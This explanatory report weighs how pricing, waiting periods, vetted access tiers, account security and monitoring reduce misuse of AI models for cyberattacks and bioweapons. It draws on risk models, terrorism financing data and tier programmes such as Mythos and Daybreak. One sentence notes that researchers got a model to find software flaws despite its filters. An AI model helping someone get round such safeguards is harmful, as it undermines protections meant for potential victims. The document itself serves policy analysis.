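Most computer crime is committed for money, so a tool that makes it easier can attract people who have no wish to hurt anyone. Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI built nine models of cyberattacks and used each to estimate the harm with little or no AI, with 2025 AI systems, and with systems able to solve every task in two security benchmarks. In seven of the nine models, the 2025 systems already increased expected damage, and the more capable systems generally increased it considerably further.

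Expected harm is the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. If each of these four factors rises by half, the harm is about five times as high. In Righetti's model, by comparison, the increase comes from skill and from the number of attempts, which is a guess. Because a hacker can attack repeatedly, the same number of new users can also produce many more incidents.

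The models showed no consistent pattern of AI helping weak attackers more than strong ones, which counts against a general rule that AI mostly empowers beginners. The estimates are tentative. Nine security experts estimated the effects of AI for one scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates at scale. The simulated experts often predicted smaller increases in the numbers of attackers and attempts than the human experts did. The human experts disagreed far more about these numbers than about the chances of success, so here too the number of people who would try is among the least certain inputs. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

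### Do more users also mean more defenders?

Nearly all users are harmless, and some write software, run hospitals or develop vaccines. Wider access might therefore reduce harm by making attacks less likely to succeed or less damaging when they do. Expected harm is proportional to the number of users times the chance that an attack succeeds times the damage a successful attack does. If the number of users doubles and nothing else about them changes, expected harm falls only if better defence cuts the product of the other two factors by more than half. More generally, if that product shrinks in proportion to 1/Nᵃ, where N is the number of users, expected harm is proportional to N^(1 − a), so it falls as access widens only when a is greater than 1.

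Computer security can sometimes meet this condition. One person who finds a flaw can help protect millions, because copies of a fix cost almost nothing. Many defenders are also scattered among small firms and volunteer projects, so they benefit from a tool that everybody can use. Amodei sees at least some hope that defence could keep up with attack in this field, given enough investment. The argument fails where people are slow to install fixes or can't replace old equipment, because attackers can use the same discovery in the meantime.

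In biology the condition is much harder to meet. Amodei points out that a disease spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require huge numbers of people to be organised quickly. Sotos adds that even after a remedy has been designed, someone has to notice the attack, identify the agent, and then test, manufacture and distribute the remedy before the disease takes hold. A different agent may also require a different remedy.

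By Righetti's figures, defences would need to prevent about 86% of the expected deaths to cancel a sevenfold increase in risk. His median totals imply about 1.3 million deaths per epidemic. That would have to fall to about 190,000, unless better defences also stopped many outbreaks from spreading. Faster vaccines, cleaner indoor air and early detection might eventually provide that much protection. They would also protect people against natural epidemics, so they are worth having even if they don't cancel the added risk from AI.

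The timing matters as much as the size of the effect. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones because, even if both are bound to arrive, their order can determine how much damage occurs. Releasing a system to everyone on the same day gives attackers and defenders access at the same time, but a hospital network or a vaccine programme may need years to turn better tools into protection. The people who design vaccines or monitor outbreaks are also a small group, so they can have the tool without a billion others getting it. The case for broad access as a defence is therefore strongest where defenders are numerous and scattered, as in computer security, and weakest where a few specialised institutions provide most of the protection.

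## Does charging for access keep dangerous people out?

Charging for a tool reduces the number of people who use it, but it reduces expected misuse only if some of the people it keeps away would have done harm. A tiny charge per message can make spam unprofitable, because spammers send millions of messages and earn a fraction of a cent on each. A charge may not deter someone planning a single massacre, who needs the tool for a few weeks or months, compares its price with the cost of the whole plan, and may not expect to need the money afterwards.

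### Spam, fraud and the cost of one more attempt

In 1992 the computer scientists Dwork and Naor proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle, lasting some seconds, for each email it sent. An ordinary person would hardly notice the delay, but the puzzles would limit how many messages a machine could send in a day. In 2004 Bill Gates promised that spam would disappear by 2006. Clayton (2017) writes in *Why SPAM exists in 2017* that Gates was relying on a scheme of this kind.

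The economic case for charging for email looks strong. Laurie and Clayton report in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* that spammers in 2004 charged advertisers about 0.005 cents per email, and that about three recipients in 100,000 bought something. An advertiser therefore paid $1.67 per sale (0.005 cents ÷ 0.00003). A charge of one cent per email would have added $333 per sale, far more than the $50 to $85 that a mortgage lead or a mobile phone sale was worth. But Laurie and Clayton point out that it would also have cost $91 billion a year, which is one reason for using puzzles instead of money.

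They object that honest and dishonest senders are too alike for the puzzles to separate. To make spam unprofitable, the puzzles would have to limit each machine to about 2,000 emails a day. The average computer sent about 60, but spammers would buy machines up to four times as fast as other people's, so a puzzle hard enough to stop them could leave other people able to send only about eight times the average. Spammers could also hijack other people's computers. If they had a million, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would require a limit of 250 emails a day, about four times the average. Many honest people send far more than that average. At one British internet provider, limits this tight would have blocked legitimate email from 0.6% to 1.6% of customers on a typical day, and from 5% to 13% if applied hour by hour. Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the idea unusable,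 according to the technology site CircleID.

A charge per use therefore works well only if abusers use a service far more than everyone else and have to cover the charge from their own resources. A person planning one attack may ask a chatbot no more questions than a student does, and would then be charged no more than the student.

Website addresses provide a more recent test. In *INFERMAL* (2025), Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues examined 14,500 domain names that criminals had registered for phishing, which means tricking people into giving away passwords or card details. They compared sellers and types of address to see which attracted the most abuse. A list price one dollar lower was associated with 6.6% more phishing domains, and a one-dollar promotional discount with 49% more. Their abstract applies the 49% figure to any cut in fees, but the underlying model treats list prices and discounts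 separately, as does the Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*. Phishing domains cost $4.71 on average, compared with $8.62 for harmless ones, according to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025).

These are correlations, and they don't show that a higher price would filter out criminals in particular. When Nosyk and colleagues compared phishing domains directly with harmless ones, the list price did not reliably distinguish them, and each dollar of discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by only 1.3%. Low prices attract legitimate buyers too. Some criminals also paid high prices, such as $69 for an address imitating the US Postal Service, perhaps with stolen cards.

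Abusers can also move elsewhere. When the Chinese registry raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and demanded more paperwork, spammers switched to other countries' addresses. The closure of Freenom, a company that gave domain names away, seems to have had a larger effect. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) cites an industry group that saw phishing drop suddenly after the closure in 2023 and then stay roughly level. Cheap names remain easy to find, though. Interisle, a consulting firm, estimates that malicious buyers made 10% to 20% of new registrations under generic endings such as .com in 2025.

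For AI, this suggests charging by usage. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect criminals who want money to adopt AI if it substantially cuts their costs or lets them target many victims at once. A price per message reduces both advantages. A flat monthly fee does so only if use is capped, because otherwise a fraudster who generates a million messages pays the same as someone who generates a few.

### What a plot costs

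*The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015) uses court documents and press reports to estimate the costs of 40 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. Thirty cells spent less than $10,000, including twenty that spent at least $1,000. Only three spent more than $20,000. The attackers who spent the least bought a knife for about $3. These figures leave out food and housing. For plots that the police stopped, they include only what the plotters had already spent, so some of those plots would have cost more if completed.

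Nearly half of the cells paid for everything themselves, mostly from wages and savings. None did so before 2001, but 61% did from 2008 to 2013. *Funding in Place* (Bauer and Levitt, 2022) describes a continuing trend towards self-financed individuals and small cells. Self-financed cells were also more likely to carry out their attack: 53% did, compared with 21% of those with outside support. Oftedal attributes this to self-financed cells being smaller, choosing simpler attacks and having no financial ties to known terrorists.

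Chatbot subscriptions commonly cost $20 a month. Three months would cost $60, adding between 0.6% and 6% to the cost of a plot costing $1,000 to $10,000. Paying by volume can be just as cheap. AI companies measure text in word fragments called tokens. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 20,000 words of answers a day would cost about $20 a month. The price matters even less for someone trying to make a virus. Righetti cites estimates of $10,000 to $100,000 for the equipment, so a year's subscription would add at most 2.4%.

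Still, some plotters are poor. In almost a third of Oftedal's cases, the cell or its members showed signs of being short of money. Saajid Badat, who was supposed to blow up an airliner in 2001, said he agreed to carry the bomb to Britain only because al-Qaeda paid for a ticket he could not afford. The plotters behind the failed car bombs in London in 2007 included a hospital doctor, but they still had to ask a colleague for £1,300. A price of thousands of dollars would probably have stopped some of these plotters, but it would also have excluded nearly every student and small business.

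### A pricing example

Suppose that a billion people use a free tool and ten of them intend to use it for an attack. The company then starts charging, which drives away 90% of ordinary users but only 20% of the dangerous ones. That leaves about 100 million ordinary users and eight dangerous ones. If all ten are equally capable, expected misuse falls by 20%. But the dangerous share of users rises from one in 100 million to one in 12.5 million, so a randomly chosen user is eight times as likely to be dangerous as before.

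If a price drives away a share o of ordinary users and a share d of dangerous ones, expected misuse falls by d, and the proportion of remaining users who are dangerous is multiplied by (1 − d)/(1 − o). The table keeps o at 90% and varies d. All the percentages are assumptions.

| Dangerous users driven away | Fall in expected misuse | Danger per remaining user, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
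| 0% | 0% | 10 times |
| 20% | 20% | 8 times |
| 50% | 50% | 5 times |
| 90% | 90% | the same |
| 95% | 95% | half |

The last row might describe spammers, who are more sensitive to price than ordinary users. In the first three rows, a company that compared its paying customers with its former free users could conclude that charging had attracted dangerous people, when it had only driven away a larger share of the harmless users than of the dangerous ones.

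The 20% is also probably too high. People who give up over a small fee are likely to be the least committed or the least able. If the two who leave were half as likely to succeed as the others, expected misuse would fall by 11%. If one of those two also switched to a free rival or an open-weight model that was just as useful, the drop would be less than 6%.

Companies could replace some of these assumptions with data. If they changed prices in some countries but not others, they could see how many ordinary users leave. OpenAI could help estimate the share of dangerous users by publishing how many of the people it refers to the police had paid accounts. If 5% of all users paid but 20% of the referred users did, paying users would be nearly five times as likely as free users to be referred. That comparison would have to adjust for how much each group writes, since the company has more chances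 to notice heavy users. Police records could show whether attackers paid for their tools and what they did when they reached the limits of a free account.

### Time as a price

An attacker can borrow or steal money but usually has to put in the time personally. Righetti's persistence curve describes how many people would do so. Of those who put in one month, the share still trying after t months is

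S(t) = 1/tᵃ,

with a best guess of 1 for a. The share is then simply 1/t, so 8% last a year, as the first section mentioned. The range for a is 0.5 to 1.55, which puts the share who last a year anywhere from 2% to 29%.

Righetti compared several kinds of evidence. Hadshar used public reports to estimate how long plotters had worked on their plans, and biosecurity specialists and superforecasters estimated in a survey how long lone attackers would keep working on a biological weapon.

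| Share still trying after | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 plots with unconventional weapons | at least 46% | at least 38% | at least 23% | at least 8% |
| 14 lone-actor plots, mostly with explosives | at least 67% | at least 33% | at least 7% | at least 7% |
| Specialists' median forecast | 50% | 20% | 8% | – |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 50% | 25% | 8% | – |
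| Righetti's curve | 32% | 16% | 8% | 4% |

Righetti also looked at how quickly people abandon diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses. The decline is similar, but this is only a rough check because most people are less committed to these goals than a terrorist is to an attack.

The curve is a rough guess. Each set of plots has fewer than fifteen cases, and someone had to estimate the months of effort from press accounts. Police arrests ended many of the plots, and when a plotter was ready after two months, we can't know whether they would have continued for six. Both problems make plotters look less persistent than they are. But the data also leave out people who gave up early and quietly, which makes plotters look more persistent. That omission could justify the curve's steep start, which puts it below every other row at three months. The forecasts are uncertain too. Righetti's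 main text gives them as about 35%, 15% and 5%, lower than the appendix figures in the table.

If the curve is roughly right, changes in the time needed have predictable effects.

| Work needed now | Share who last | If it takes one month more | If a tool halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 33% | 100% |
| 3 months | 33% | 25% | 67% |
| 6 months | 17% | 14% | 33% |
| 12 months | 8.3% | 7.7% | 17% |

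Adding a month of work stops a third of the people who would otherwise finish a two-month project, but only one in thirteen of those who would finish a year-long one. Halving the work doubles the number who finish, however long the project was to begin with. With the extreme values of a, halving the work would multiply that number by 1.4 or 2.9.

Persistence improves the chance of success but doesn't guarantee it. The median respondent in Righetti's survey gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of making a virus with three months of effort, 3.5% with six and 7% with twelve. On those estimates, people who last at least a year would account for 63% of expected successes, although fewer than one in ten would last that long. If a safeguard added three months to the work at every stage, half as many people would get as far as people now get in three months, but by the 1/t curve, expected successes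 would fall by only about a third.

A tool that saves time gives more tries to people who would otherwise have given up. In Righetti's invented example, eight people are willing to work for one month and two for three months. One month allows one try, with a 10% chance of success, and three months allow three tries, with a 50% chance overall. The expected number of successes is 8 × 10% + 2 × 50% = 1.8. If a tool fits three tries into one month, the expected number rises to 10 × 50% = 5. The example assumes that people learn from failure, because three independent tries at 10% would give only a 27% chance of success. Without learning, the tool would double the expected successes, from 1.3 to 2.7, instead of nearly tripling them.

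However, the curve describes months of effort, with failures and boredom, while a company that makes new customers wait a month for access requires no effort from them. A patient attacker can do something else in the meantime. A waiting period should work better against people in a crisis, such as the many school attackers who began preparing less than a month ahead, but those attackers mostly used guns and knives and had little need for the tool.

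### What a payment adds besides cost

A payment usually links an account to a bank or a card, and so to a person, though it verifies identity less thoroughly than a full identity check. Nosyk and colleagues found 30% more phishing domains where sellers accepted cryptocurrency and 74% fewer where they accepted bank transfers. They suggest that criminals avoid transfers because these are traceable, but this can't fully explain the difference, because almost no criminal had to use a transfer. Buyers could have paid by card for 99.7% of the phishing domains. Sellers that accept transfers may have a different kind of customer. Sellers that checked an email address or phone number before the purchase had 70% fewer phishing domains, which suggests that even a weak obstacle can help.

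A payment record is more useful for investigating a suspect than for finding one. The London car bombers bought five used cars, petrol and nails with their own wages, and nothing in their finances looked suspicious at the time. But records of international bank transfers helped the authorities with several other cases in Oftedal's study. Similarly, police could use a card number to identify who wrote an alarming message, but not to work out which of a billion customers might be dangerous.

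Requiring payment also makes duplicate accounts harder to open. Anyone can open a hundred free accounts with a hundred email addresses, but if a company accepts each card only once, an abuser needs a hundred cards. This makes it harder for spammers to multiply their free allowances and for banned users to return. Automation weakens the limit. Sellers that let software register domains or open accounts had about five times as many phishing domains as sellers that didn't. Criminals with enough stolen cards can also get around a one-card rule. Somebody planning a single attack needs only one account and one card, so the limit affects them only if they are banned and try to return.

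### Falling prices

Any protection a high price offers is temporary, because developers can train an equally good AI model for less money each year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this to better chips, which provide more computation per dollar, and better algorithms, which need less computation for the same result. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

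The rates they cite fit that example. The computation available per dollar doubled about every two years, and the computation needed for image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost by a factor of about 3.6 a year (2^0.5 × 2^1.33), close to the factor of 3.8 a year in the fall from $1,000 to $5. The cost of training language models fell at a similar rate. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company said it could match the performance for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of 3.2 a year. At 3.6 a year, a model that costs $4.6 million to train would cost $10,000, more than most of Oftedal's cells spent, in just under five years. Most people would have to wait longer, because training also takes data and skilled engineers.

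Pilz and colleagues distinguish two consequences. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that the same money buys a better model, so the biggest spenders stay ahead and usually discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. The access effect matters more for misuse, because an attacker whose model is good enough to help make a weapon doesn't need a better one. The performance effect matters for defence, because it gives the leading companies some time to warn others and build protection before the same ability becomes cheap.

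Most people never train a model, so their access depends on what companies sell or release. A company can offer a new ability to millions of customers on the day it is ready, and anyone who publishes an open-weight model removes the training cost for everybody else. If the price of using a given ability also fell by a factor of 3.6 a year, charging ten times as much would keep out a person with a fixed budget for about 22 months. That rate is an assumption based on training costs up to 2022.

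## How much do vetting and access tiers reduce misuse?

A company can also restrict access by vetting its customers. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, at the same price. Anybody with a paid plan can use Fable, but filters limit what it will do in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser filters, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted customers can use it. Mythos is therefore an access tier, a level of service open only to people who meet a condition. Here, customers must prove who they are and what they work on.

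### What the companies check

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that when Fable's filters flag a question, a weaker model usually answers it, either Opus 4.8 (for cybersecurity) or Opus 5 (for biology). Customers can apply to one of two verification programmes if the filters disrupt their legitimate work. The cybersecurity programme has three levels, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

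| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals, including independent researchers | Organisations that test security by simulating attacks | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids |
| What Anthropic asks for | Proof of identity or business registration, a description of the work, secure accounts | Also evidence of professional testing, company-controlled devices and background checks on staff | Also proof of authority to test such systems; the US government takes part in the review |
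| What it unlocks | Analysing malicious software, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Authorised simulated attacks and the tools for them | Authorised high-risk tests of critical infrastructure |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have existed for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent piece of work or a client reference. Organisations attest to their own security measures, including the background checks, so Anthropic relies partly on their word for these. Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems, and the organisation needs a second approval to serve clients. Extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage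 are forbidden at every level, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time.

The second programme, for the life sciences, gives approved professionals models with more permissive biology filters. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from August 2026, says the company was developing the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak Access, has two tiers, Blue and Red, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*. Individuals and organisations can apply, and OpenAI weighs their identity, the intended use, the risk and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity for others, according to its *Trusted Access for Cyber*. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals go through a government ID check and bank-style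 identity checks. In its Japanese application form for companies, OpenAI acknowledges that these measures will not prevent all misuse. It expects them to reduce the risk substantially in combination with other safeguards, but gives no figure.

Most of these checks establish who somebody is, whether their job is real and how well they protect their account, but reveal little about what the person intends. How much a tier reduces misuse therefore depends on how many dangerous people apply and how many of them can't be told apart from legitimate applicants.

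### The arithmetic of a tier

Suppose that a company gives the full version of a tool to 1% of its users and a harmless version to the rest. If dangerous people apply no more often than others, and vetting can't recognise them, 1% of them get in, and 1% of the expected misuse remains. If they apply ten times as often, 10% remains. If vetting then rejects half of them, 5% remains. In symbols, the remaining share is

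x = a × k × (1 − q),

where a is the share of ordinary users in the tier, k is how many times as often dangerous people apply, and q is the share of dangerous applicants whom vetting rejects.

The public version is rarely harmless, though. If it carries a fraction g of the full version's risk, the remaining share is x + (1 − x) × g. The last column of the table assumes g is 20%.

| Dangerous people apply | Vetting rejects | Misuse left if the public version is harmless | Misuse left if it carries 20% of the risk |
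|---|---|---|---|
| As often as others | None of them | 1% | 21% |
| 10 times as often | None of them | 10% | 28% |
| 10 times as often | Half | 5% | 24% |
| 10 times as often | 90% | 1% | 21% |
| 100 times as often | Half | 50% | 60% |

In the third row, raising the rejection rate from 50% to 90% would only cut remaining misuse from 24% to 21%. Halving the risk of the public version would cut remaining misuse to less than 15%. A company with a small access tier and weak public filters should usually improve the filters first.

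Actual access tiers can be very small. About 200 organisations were due to have access to Mythos in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). If each had 75 users, the current limit for Red Team Access, the tier would include 15,000 people. At the corrected rate of 0.002 to 0.003 serious attempts at catastrophic harm per million person-years, a random group of that size would produce one attempt every 22,000 to 33,000 years on average. Even at a thousand times that rate, there would be one attempt every few decades.

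But applicants are not a random sample of users. A billion users would include two or three people a year who make such an attempt. If all of them applied and half got in, the tier would admit at least one a year, however few legitimate users it had. The result depends on k, which outsiders can't observe. Companies could help outsiders estimate it by publishing how many applications they reject for false documents or invented employers.

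The stricter levels probably keep k down because they require things that take time to acquire, such as a year-old company with certified staff. Someone in a sudden crisis would not have these, and according to Righetti's persistence curve, few plotters would keep going long enough to get them. This reasoning applies less well to criminals who want money. They are far more numerous than would-be mass killers, they can work in organised groups, and they could spread the effort and expense of getting approved over many crimes.

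Few studies compare places with and without such checks. Findings on gun permits and on sellers of website addresses suggest that a modest check can help. However, states and sellers that check buyers also differ in other ways from those that don't, and neither comparison shows how many of the people turned away got what they wanted elsewhere.

### People who passed the checks

Airline pilots go through much stricter checks, including regular medical examinations, than any AI customer. Righetti's rate of one attempted murder-suicide per 3 million pilot-years is too low, because it uses a recent number of pilots for the whole period since 1970, and airlines employed far fewer in the 1970s. If the average over the period was half the recent number, the rate doubles to about 0.65 per million pilot-years. Adding two suspected cases, the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 in 2014 and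 the crash of a China Eastern airliner in 2022, would raise it to almost 0.9.

Even the uncorrected rate is at least six times the rate of lone-actor terrorism in rich countries. Checks on pilots may still help. We don't know how many dangerous applicants the airlines turned away, and a pilot needs almost no preparation to kill everybody on board, whereas a terrorist usually has to plan and find a weapon. Partly for this reason, Righetti thinks attempts to cause an epidemic must be more than ten times as rare as these crashes. Still, the comparison shows that vetting can't be relied on to push the rate below the general public's when an approved person can do enormous harm in a few minutes.

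Vetting also goes out of date. The co-pilot who crashed a Germanwings airliner in 2015, killing 150 people, had earlier been treated for depression and suicidal tendencies. Such a history is a very poor predictor because nearly everyone who has one is harmless, and pilots who fear losing their licence have a reason to hide it. A company that verifies a customer only once will likewise miss anything that changes afterwards.

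Having a colleague present seems to have made more difference than the original check. The Germanwings co-pilot had locked the captain out of the cockpit. In 2013, a captain on a flight from Mozambique locked out his co-pilot before a crash that killed 33 people. When the captain of a Japan Airlines flight tried to crash it in 1982, the rest of the crew partly regained control, and 150 of the 174 people on board survived. On 30 September 2026, a Flydubai first officer allegedly stabbed the captain in flight. Passengers overpowered him, two pilots travelling as passengers landed the aircraft, and nobody died. Organisations can provide a similar safeguard if colleagues see one another's work, which is a good reason to keep the riskiest access tiers closed to individuals.

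The best-known case in biology is that of Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist with authorised access to anthrax at a US Army laboratory. He is the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. He died in 2008, before any court had tested the evidence. Righetti writes that the suspected motive was to win political support for Ivins's anthrax vaccine research. If that is right, the sender wanted to cause alarm and perhaps did not want to kill thousands of people.

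The attack rate implied by one such case depends on how many people had similar access. If 10,000 people had it over 25 years, the rate is one attack in 250,000 person-years, or 4 per million, which is more than a thousand times the corrected rate of catastrophic attempts among science graduates. Allowing only for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1 to 22 per million. It is probably towards the lower end, since we are looking at this group only because an attack occurred.

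The United States tightened its background checks for such work after 2001, but we can't tell from the record whether this helped. Even if none of 10,000 cleared people had attacked anyone in the 25 years since, the rule of three would only put the rate below 12 per million people per year, which is three times the rate just calculated from the Ivins case. Keeping a tier small reduces the risk, but it may also leave the operator with too little data to ever learn whether the vetting works.

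Experts also disagree about whether professionals are less dangerous to begin with. Four of Righetti's reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to radicalise, while two others argued the opposite. One of the four reasoned that such people tend to be more successful financially and less prone to religious extremism.

### Restricting biological help to biologists

Righetti's model also estimates what a biology tier would achieve. The table keeps his central inputs for the scenario with an AI coach but changes who gets the system. It assumes nobody outside the tier gets any help.

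| Who can use the system | Added releases of a virus a year | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the model, about 220 million people | 0.060 | 1.4% |
| Only the 150,000 biologists with a laboratory doctorate | 0.006 | 0.29% |
| A random tenth of those biologists | 0.0006 | 0.19% |
| Nobody | 0 | 0.17% |

Limiting access to biologists, without vetting them further, would still remove 90% of the added risk. Biologists make up 0.07% of the people in the model but account for 10% of the added risk, so the average biologist adds about 150 times as much as the average person. A tier for professionals has to admit the people most capable of misuse, so it cuts the risk by less than it cuts the number of users.

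These shares depend on the attempt rates, which are the weakest part of the model. If only the rate for science graduates is ten times too high, as the corrected figures suggest, a tier limited to biologists removes about three quarters of the added risk instead of 90%. If all the rates are ten times too high, the tier still removes 90% of the added risk, but that risk is much smaller.

Forecasts suggest that safeguards would need to be similarly effective. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, specialists and superforecasters put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at about 0.3%. Righetti interprets their answers as implying a risk of about 2% once AI provides help on roughly this scale. To bring the risk back to 0.3%, safeguards would have to prevent 85% of the epidemics expected in that scenario. An access tier that removed 90% of the increase would leave the risk at just under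 0.5%. Righetti suspects that part of the original 0.3% comes from laboratory accidents, which vetting an AI system's customers would not prevent.

An attacker would also need physical materials, so suppliers can check their customers just as AI companies can. Suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders, but opinions differ about how well this works. The median specialist in the survey thought only 10% of science graduates could get the genetic material for a dangerous virus, even if the law didn't require screening. A large group of experts put the figure much higher, and some cited private tests. One of Righetti's reviewers said nobody knows exactly how likely a big supplier is to notice a dangerous order.

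In Righetti's model, biologists are about twice as likely as other graduates to get through the practical stages of a plot, partly because suppliers have more reason to believe them. An AI company would also have reason to trust a virologist with a laboratory, who is the ideal applicant for a biology tier. If one virologist in several million intends mass harm, that person's application will look like all the others. Checks on professional status therefore work best against outsiders, who account for most of the added risk in Righetti's model.

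### Open-weight models

A company's vetting affects only people who need what that company offers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision, so nobody can check who uses it or withdraw it from someone who turns out to be dangerous.

An open-weight model limits how much misuse an access tier can prevent, just as a leaky public version does. If the best freely available model gives an attacker 20% of the added help that the restricted model would, even a perfect tier leaves 20% of the added misuse. If it gives 100%, the tier prevents none of the added misuse and only inconveniences honest users. A tier therefore becomes less useful as freely available models catch up with the restricted one, even if the company running the tier changes nothing.

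The gap between restricted models and those anyone can use may not last long. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*, when Anthropic extended access to Mythos in June 2026, it expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, which means between this month and June 2027. It warned that some might release them without safeguards. For some tasks, there was already hardly any gap. After researchers got an earlier version of Fable to identify software flaws despite its filters, Anthropic said that several other models could find the same flaws, according to the news site DIGIT. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models.

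A temporary restriction can still save many lives. Righetti's AI scenario adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. An access tier that prevented 90% of them would save 5,400 lives on average if it lasted six months, and 10,800 if it lasted a year. It would save more if defenders used the time to prepare. In cybersecurity, Anthropic intends them to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. Six to twelve months is long enough to fix a lot of software, but it helps less in biology, where defences take longer to build.

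Restricting access to a model can still reduce misuse if open-weight alternatives arrive much later or are less useful for the dangerous task. An open-weight model may match a restricted one at finding software flaws but be much worse at explaining why a laboratory procedure failed, so the two have to be compared separately for each kind of harm. How long access tiers remain useful also depends on what developers of open-weight models choose to release.

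### Stolen and borrowed accounts

A dangerous person can also skip the application and use an account approved for somebody else, which vetting applicants can't prevent. Suppose that 10% of dangerous people apply and half of them are rejected, so 5% get approved, while another 2% use other people's accounts. In total, 7% have access. Raising the rejection rate to 90% would lower the approved share to 1% and the total to 3%. Most of the remaining misuse would then come from borrowed or stolen accounts, so stricter vetting of new applicants would achieve little more.

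The companies have tightened account security accordingly. Since 1 September 2026, individuals in OpenAI's programme have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device, so a stolen password is no longer enough. Those who don't comply return to the standard level of access. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their software's digital keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. If an organisation exceeds its limit of approved users at the two higher levels, all its teams lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

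These measures protect against thieves better than against insiders. An employee with a valid device can misuse it or let a friend use it. OpenAI's terms for the programme therefore make most customers cover third-party claims arising from misuse of their approved accounts, without the usual limits on liability. This gives a company a strong financial reason to choose carefully which employees get access. The liability is less of a deterrent to an individual with few assets, and it doesn't deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

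### The cost to legitimate users

Safety filters on a public model also block honest users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while the company refined its filters. An update in August cut by about 85% the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model. Patients could then get help with lab results and students with coursework, but the model still refused work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made it unusable for professional biology and drug development.

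Better filters can't fully solve this problem, because some good and bad projects involve the same steps. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. The best argument for vetting is that when a question is equally consistent with a cure and a weapon, knowing who is asking is one of the few remaining ways to tell which one it is for.

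Righetti's figures allow a rough estimate of how valuable a person's access would have to be to justify the risk. He values the added deaths in his AI scenario at about $100 billion a year. Dividing this sum among the three groups according to the risk each adds gives the following costs.

| Group | Share of the added risk | Cost of the added risk per person a year |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory doctorate | 10% | about $67,000 |
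| Science and engineering graduates | 69% | about $3,500 |
| Others | 21% | about $100 |

If all the attempt rates are ten times too high, the costs fall to about $6,700, $350 and $10. Because Righetti's death figures are medians, the true costs could also be several times higher than these.

On either set of figures, one biologist poses a much larger risk than one member of the public. But expert help with virology could easily be worth thousands of dollars a year, and possibly tens of thousands, to a biologist who develops vaccines, while most engineers would not miss it. Admitting the riskiest group and excluding safer ones therefore makes sense if the people in the riskiest group are also the ones who need the tool. Vetting that rejected half of the dangerous biologists would halve the risk from admitting the rest.

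The restrictions mainly hurt people who do legitimate work but have weak credentials. An independent security researcher can't get more than Defense Access from Anthropic, however skilled, and a new testing firm has to wait until it is a year old. Nationality has mattered too. After a period when nobody could use Mythos 5, Anthropic restored it first to a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools, and a company could use that power to favour its own customers or partners.

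Restricting access to a narrow group does more harm in computer security than in biology, because security defenders are numerous and scattered, while most defenders in biology work for institutions that can vouch for them. Anthropic accounts for this by admitting individuals to its lowest cybersecurity tier within about two days.

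## Can monitoring find the few who are dangerous?

Vetting happens before people get access, so it misses anyone who hides a violent plan well or forms one later. A company can also monitor what people write while using its product and step in when a conversation looks dangerous. But dangerous people are so rare that even a very accurate system will mostly flag harmless ones.

### A detector that catches 99%

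Suppose a billion people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are dangerous. Software scans every conversation, flags 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 dangerous users and about a million other people, so only about one flagged user in a thousand would be dangerous.

This calculation is an example of Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. The rule is simplest with odds:

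odds after the evidence = odds before × (how often dangerous people produce the evidence ÷ how often harmless people do).

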